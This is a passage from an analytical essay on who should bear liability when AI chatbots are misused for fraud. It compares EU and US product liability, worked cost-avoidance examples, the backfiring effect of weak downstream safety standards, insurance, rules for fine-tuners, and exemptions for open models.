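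### What the four companies owe

The table shows how the EU directive and the American rules would apply to the two accidents if the products reached the market after 8 December 2026 and the American court treated software as a product, which not all courts do.

| Company | Electric shock, EU | Electric shock, US | Erased photographs, EU and US |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, upstream model provider | Liable if its model was defective and made the chatbot unsafe | Liable on the same basis, or if it substantially participated in a defective design | Probably not liable, because a model that can write warnings is not defective for that reason |
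| B, fine-tuner | Liable if its version was defective, or as manufacturer if its changes were substantial | Liable if its version was defective | Possibly liable if its training weakened the refusals and this made a difference |
| C, system provider | Liable for the whole chatbot, including the model | Liable for the whole chatbot | The most exposed, because it could have limited the chatbot to telephone bills |
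| D, deployer | Not usually liable, unless it presents the chatbot as its own | Liable mainly if it was careless | Liable mainly if it carelessly overlooked hundreds of suspicious requests |

D may face other claims. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian decision in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's statements to a customer, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for them. But in the fraud example, a stranger sent the teacher the message, and the chatbot was not used to communicate with her on D's behalf. D may owe her nothing if it took reasonable care.

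Product liability law gives the teacher little help in recovering her savings in either Europe or the United States, since American courts also generally refuse product claims for purely financial losses. Her best hope may be her bank, which is outside the supply chain. If the fraudster used her card number to make payments she had not authorised, EU payment law generally requires the bank to refund them, unless she was grossly negligent.

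## What each liability rule does to the incentive to prevent misuse

Liability can prevent fraud as well as compensate its victims, because a company that expects to pay for the losses has a reason to spend money on preventing them. How much it will spend depends on the cost of the precaution, the harm the precaution prevents, and how much of that harm the company would actually have to pay for.

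A legislator who wanted AI companies to pay for misuse could choose among four rules:

- Only the company that sells the finished product is liable. In the fraud example this is C, and the rule extends the RoHS pattern to damages.
- Only the upstream model provider, A, is liable.
- A and C are jointly liable, so a victim can claim the full amount from either, much as under EU product liability law.
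- Each company is liable only if it failed to take a reasonable precaution within its own control.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists who study law often argue that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose A could stop one kind of abuse by adding €10,000 worth of examples to its training data, while C would need a €50,000 filter. Making A liable gives the incentive to the company that can prevent the abuse for a fifth of the price, even if C is more to blame.

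*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that studies tend to find AI developers in this position. The company operating a system can do less as the model becomes more autonomous, or as the developer's knowledge of it exceeds the operator's. But Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that some developers of general systems have few cost-effective precautions available because they are so far from the end user. Both can be right, because A and C control different precautions.

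If bargaining were easy, the choice of rule might matter little. If C were liable, it could pay A to improve the AI model, much as a charger brand pays for lead-free solder. If A were liable, it could pay C to monitor users. Tsoy (2026) obtains this result in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, using a mathematical model of one provider and several competing customers. If a regulator moves part of the customers' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and everyone's profits and spending on safety stay the same. But Tsoy assumes that every company can pay what it owes, and that each customer can agree with the provider on how much safety work the customer will do.

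### Two precautions against a €10 million harm

Suppose there is a 10% chance that criminals will use C's chatbot to cause €10 million of harm, of a kind for which victims can claim. The expected harm is €1 million. Two precautions are available:

- A can build a safeguard into its model for €0.2 million. This cuts the chance of harm by six percentage points and saves 0.06 × €10 million = €0.6 million.
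- C can monitor its users for €0.1 million. This cuts the chance by two points and saves 0.02 × €10 million = €0.2 million.

Both are worth buying. Together they cost €0.3 million and leave a 2% chance of harm, or €0.2 million in expected harm, so the total cost falls from €1 million to €0.5 million.

If only C is liable and it has €1 million in assets, it cannot lose more than €1 million, however large the harm. The safeguard would save C 0.06 × €1 million = €0.06 million and monitoring would save it €0.02 million, so C buys neither. If the harm occurs, the victims recover at most a tenth of their losses.

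If C could pay damages in full, it would buy the monitoring and offer A between €0.2 million and €0.6 million for the safeguard. C would need about €3.3 million in assets for the safeguard to be worth its price, and €5 million for the monitoring to be. A company with €4 million would therefore pay its supplier for a safer model but not monitor its own users.

If only A is liable and can pay in full, it builds the safeguard. It would also gain by paying C up to €0.2 million for monitoring, if it can check that C does the work. If it can't check, C could take the money and do nothing, so A probably builds only the safeguard, and the total cost is €0.6 million.

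Under joint liability, A has to cover the €9 million that C cannot pay. The safeguard saves A €0.54 million, so A builds it. Monitoring would save A a further €0.18 million, which gives A a reason to fund it. The victims receive full compensation.

However, joint liability can weaken incentives when both companies are rich. If a court always splits the damages equally, monitoring saves C 0.02 × €5 million = €0.1 million, which is exactly what monitoring costs. With B as a third equal contributor, the saving falls to about €0.07 million, and C will not monitor unless the others help to pay. A court can avoid this by assigning a larger share of the damages to a company that skipped its precaution.

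The fourth rule needs no contract if both companies can pay for the whole harm. A builds the safeguard and C monitors, because each would otherwise risk having to pay for all of it. But if C has only €1 million and A has built the safeguard, C's expected liability from not monitoring is 0.04 × €1 million = €0.04 million, which is less than monitoring costs. A has no reason to pay for C's monitoring, because it has already taken its own precaution. If both companies take their precautions and the harm still happens, which has a 2% chance, neither owes the victims anything.

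The table gives the total cost of precautions and expected harm under each rule, in millions of euros. It assumes that A can always pay.

| Who is liable | C has €1m, no contract with A | C has €1m, contracts work | C can pay in full, no contract | C can pay in full, contracts work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A alone | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| A and C jointly, in equal shares | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 or 0.6 | 0.5 |
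| Each for its own precautions | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The RoHS-like rule in the first row does badly unless C is rich and can bargain with A. This result assumes that the safeguard is more effective than the monitoring. If their figures were swapped, and C could pay in full but had no contract with A, making C liable would cost €0.6 million and making A liable would cost €0.9 million. Fraud may be closer to the swapped case, because C can limit its chatbot to telephone bills, while A's other customers need a model that writes letters. The original figures are more realistic for dangerous biological knowledge, because only A can leave it out of the training data.

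The calculation also assumes that companies respond to the prospect of paying damages. That is plausible, but Siegmann and Anderljung found little evidence on whether EU liability rules had changed companies' behaviour.

### What stops the companies from bargaining

Lawyers call a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence from environmental law that such companies take less care. Large AI companies are judgment-proof mainly in catastrophes, but much less harm can exceed what smaller ones are able to pay. According to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), early-stage companies with limited funds often provide AI legal services, and their possible liability can far exceed their assets. Even companies that investors once valued highly can run out of money. Futurism reported that Character.AI,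 for example, declared bankruptcy in October 2026.

A contract does not solve this. A could promise to indemnify C for the full €10 million, but C has only €1 million to lose, so it would not pay for cover beyond that amount.

Compulsory insurance might give C an incentive to prevent misuse. If C had to insure against the full €10 million, a premium that matched the risk would be €1 million a year without either precaution and €0.2 million with both. Monitoring would cost C €0.1 million and save it €0.2 million in premiums, and C would also have a reason to pay for A's safeguard. The law would have to require the insurance, because C gains nothing by insuring against losses it would never pay.

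Even if C took both precautions, they and the premium would cost it €0.5 million a year before the insurer added its own costs and profit, and a small company might close rather than pay. The insurer must also be able to tell whether C is monitoring its users. If it charges every chatbot company the same premium, C saves nothing by being careful. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance can make companies less careful in this way, a problem called "moral hazard", and proposes tying liability to evidence that a company had checked its system's limits.

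A compliance duty avoids part of the problem, because an authority can act before any harm occurs. It can order C to monitor its users or stop selling the chatbot. A company with few assets may still have a profitable business that it does not want to lose.

Unequal bargaining power matters less in theory than in practice. If C is liable for the full harm and A is the only possible supplier, A can charge €0.59 million for a safeguard that cost it €0.2 million, and C will still gain by paying. But in practice, a provider with thousands of customers may offer them all the same terms and refuse to negotiate. Williams and colleagues note that an indemnity in the terms of service can favour either side, so A's standard terms might make C cover A's losses, even those A could have prevented.

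The order in which the companies act also matters. In Tsoy's model, the provider spends money on safety before it negotiates fees. Suppose C can pay in full and A has already spent €0.2 million on the safeguard, which is worth €0.6 million to C. If A negotiates well and gets half of that value, it receives €0.3 million and makes a profit. If it gets only a quarter, it receives €0.15 million and would have done better not to build the safeguard. Having many customers helps because A can build the safeguard once and charge each of them for it, but Tsoy finds that the provider may still invest too little.

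Even if C is willing to pay for a safer model, the deal may fail because C can't tell whether A has delivered one. Unlike lead in solder, a model's tendency to assist fraud can't be reliably tested. A competitor can make the same promises, leave out the safeguard and charge less. A could reassure C by promising to pay C's losses if the model helps criminals, but they might then argue over whether the model or C's instructions were at fault.

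### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Minimum safety standards can also change how the companies divide the work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical game to show that a weak standard that applies only to downstream companies can reduce safety. The game models compliance duties and does not include damages or victims.

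The players are a regulator, a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's model. In the fraud example, the developer is A and the specialist could be B or C; call it C here. They move in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for A, for C or for both.
2. A and C agree how to share the revenue.
3. A develops the model to a certain level of safety.
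4. C sees this level and decides how much safety to add.
5. The product earns revenue, which A and C share.

Either company can withdraw, in which case neither earns anything. In the simplest version, safer products earn more, and each extra unit of safety costs more than the one before. If *s* is A's share of the revenue, *a* is the safety of A's model and *f* is the safety of the finished product, the profits in the paper's worked example are:

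A's profit = *s* × *f* − *a*²

C's profit = (1 − *s*) × *f* − (*f* − *a*)²

Suppose A and C split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25 units of safety, so C's finished product reaches 0.5. The regulator then requires the product to reach 0.49, which it already exceeds. But A now knows that C must meet the requirement whatever A does, so A contributes nothing, saves its costs and still receives half the revenue. C provides all the safety and barely makes a profit, but it earns more than it would by withdrawing.

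| Minimum safety | A contributes | C contributes | Finished product | A's profit | C's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for C only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1.0 for C only | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for A and 1.0 for C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A reduction from 0.5 to 0.49 is small, but with an equal split any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, in some cases by almost a quarter. If the companies instead choose the split that maximises their combined profit, they divide the effort differently, but the 0.49 rule still results in a safety of 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak minimum that applies only to the specialist will reduce safety however the two companies share the revenue, as long as each receives some of it.

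The last row shows why companies might welcome regulation. Both A and C earn more than they would without it. They need the rule to make their promises credible, because once A has done its share, C would otherwise earn more by doing less than it agreed to.

#### What would change the result

A minimum above the level the companies would reach anyway cannot backfire in this way. A minimum of 1.0 for C alone makes the product as safe as minimums for both would, but it leaves C with no profit and so little reason to stay in business.

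A rule can backfire only if buyers also pay for safety. Otherwise A would not invest in safety without regulation, and the rule would have no investment to reduce. It is doubtful that buyers will pay to prevent some kinds of misuse. The telephone company that buys C's chatbot does not bear the fraud victim's loss, so it may pay little extra for a chatbot that refuses to help with fraud.

Tsoy's model includes competing downstream companies and does not produce the backfiring effect. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not modelling competition and fee negotiations directly. The timing of the negotiations probably matters too. If A and C agree on a revenue share before A does its work, A gains nothing by saving C the cost of complying, but if they negotiate fees afterwards, A can charge for that saving. In that case, a minimum standard for the downstream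 companies gives A a reason to do at least as much as before, although a very strict standard may lead customers to stop using the model.

Both models assume perfect enforcement, and the Swedish inspections of chargers show that this is optimistic. The backfiring result is a good reason not to copy RoHS with a weak standard for C alone, but it doesn't mean that every such standard will make AI products less safe.

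### Regulating the companies that fine-tune

A legislator who wants rules for both ends of the chain still has to decide how to treat companies in the middle, like B. Williams and colleagues compare regulating these companies directly, regulating them through A, and relying on existing liability law and voluntary guidance.

Under direct regulation, an authority could stop someone from supplying a dangerous modification, and well-meaning fine-tuners would know what they had to do. The best objection is that there are too many fine-tuners for an authority to examine. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, had over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 and over 18,000 by the end of that year. The paperwork would also burden small companies most.

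Regulating through A gives the authority far fewer companies to supervise. A could check who its customers are, watch for dangerous training data and refuse some modifications. It could also make the original model safer than necessary, as a "buffer" against changes customers are likely to make. But A can't foresee every modification, and many of these measures are impractical once it has published its model. A company might also evade a rule by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning the parent was forbidden to do.

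Existing liability law covers dangers that no regulator thought to list. But it applies only after someone has suffered harm, and the victim may be unable to prove what B did wrong.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and making any duties on upstream companies cover the risks of modification. They would add duties for fine-tuners only if modified models continued to cause enough harm. Even then, the duties would apply only to companies that modified a regulated model and either knowingly made significant changes to its safeguards or had other reasons to expect an unacceptable risk. These companies would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable.

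This would spare most small companies, but it might also spare B, which weakened A's refusals by accident. If the guidance included a warning that ordinary customer-service data can weaken a model's refusals, B would find it harder to claim it had no reason to expect trouble. Courts might also use the guidance to decide whether B had taken reasonable care.

### Dividing the duties

Reed and colleagues would keep the company using the AI as the main responsible party, but would also give others duties based on how much they contribute to the risk, what they know, what they control and how well they can prevent harm. Blycha and colleagues apply a similar idea to liability. They describe an AI system as a stack of layers, from computing hardware to records of what the system did, and argue that liability for a failure in one layer can fall on whoever controls that layer. Recording C as the owner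 of the finished system would not make C responsible for layers it cannot control.

Basing liability on control is attractive because no company pays for something it had no power to change. But Wang and colleagues observe that the lines between companies are often blurry, because downstream use changes the product itself. If B's transcripts weaken A's refusals and C's instructions weaken them further, the fault isn't in any single layer. A victim who had to identify the layer at fault before suing would be worse off than under joint liability. Legislators could avoid this by letting victims claim from any of the companies and using control only to divide the damages among them afterwards.

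Dividing duties also requires each company to know what the others are doing. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) recommends that companies tell each other about modifications and share information mainly with companies they already have contracts with. For instance, A would tell C before replacing the model, and C would tell B if it gave the chatbot a new purpose. Companies would publish some information, exchange some in confidence, and give the most sensitive only to regulators. The AI Office would supply template contract terms that companies could choose to use.

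CERRE argues for using existing contracts because the seller of a high-risk system may be unable to identify every company further up its supply chain, let alone negotiate with each one. But a supplier with a strong market position can ignore voluntary terms, and a company that downloads a free model may have no contractual partner to notify. The proposal would work better if the law required companies to share a minimum amount of information, as the AI Act already does for some model providers.

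### Open models and small companies

Developers who give their models away have a strong argument against upstream liability. In the numerical example, A would pay €0.2 million for the safeguard and another €0.4 million in expected damages if nobody monitors users. A commercial provider can recover this €0.6 million through its fees. A university that publishes a model for free cannot, and it would probably stop publishing. Researchers and small companies would then lose a model that most of them used harmlessly.

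The victims can reply that a free model harms them as much as a sold one. If the university leaves out the safeguard, it saves €0.2 million but raises the expected harm to others by €0.6 million. An exemption is therefore easier to defend for models that add little to what criminals can already do than for the most capable ones. The AI Act similarly denies its open-source exemptions to models with systemic risk.

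Another possibility is to put more responsibility on people who modify open models. Williams and colleagues point out that these people can examine the model's parameters, so they may be better able than companies that fine-tune through an API to find and reduce the risks they create. This rule works for a business like B, but not for a criminal who downloads a model and removes its safeguards.

Each new duty costs small companies that sell finished products a larger share of their income than it costs large companies, and if many small companies leave the market, customers will have fewer choices. But relieving them of liability would remove the little incentive that a company with €1 million in assets has to prevent misuse, and would leave its victims without compensation. Simpler paperwork or group insurance would help small companies without moving the cost of accidents to the public.

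### Access to models and competition

A provider liable for everything its customers do may restrict what they can do. Williams and colleagues warn that upstream companies might ban modifications or keep customers' conversations for long periods to look for misuse. Bans would hurt companies with a legitimate need for modifications, and keeping conversations would threaten privacy. Large companies can absorb legal costs more easily than new competitors, so liability might leave fewer model providers.

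*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes rewarding developers who take part in a system of private oversight by protecting them from tort claims (ordinary claims for damages) when users misuse their models. Developers would still have duties under statutes such as consumer protection law. In a milder version, courts would presume that the developer was not liable but allow the victim to prove otherwise.

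In the numerical example, full protection removes A's financial reason to build the safeguard. The total cost rises to €1 million if C has few assets, unless the private overseers require the safeguard and check that A has built it. The scheme therefore depends on overseers willing to be strict with companies that joined voluntarily. The milder version leaves A some reason to be careful, but victims would need evidence that A mostly holds.

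*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* answers the worry about competition by citing scholars who expect the industry to produce natural monopolies with or without liability. The paper thus concedes much of the point, and the prediction may be too pessimistic, since the best open models are only a few months behind the leading commercial ones.

Higher fees are partly the purpose of liability. Even with both precautions, C's chatbot costs €0.5 million a year in precautions and expected harm. If A passes this cost on and C cannot earn enough to pay it, the chatbot may be doing more harm than good, although its users may value it at more than they pay. This argument supports making A pay for harm that it could have prevented at a reasonable cost. It is much weaker for harm that only C could have prevented, where A's cheapest response may be to refuse to supply small companies.
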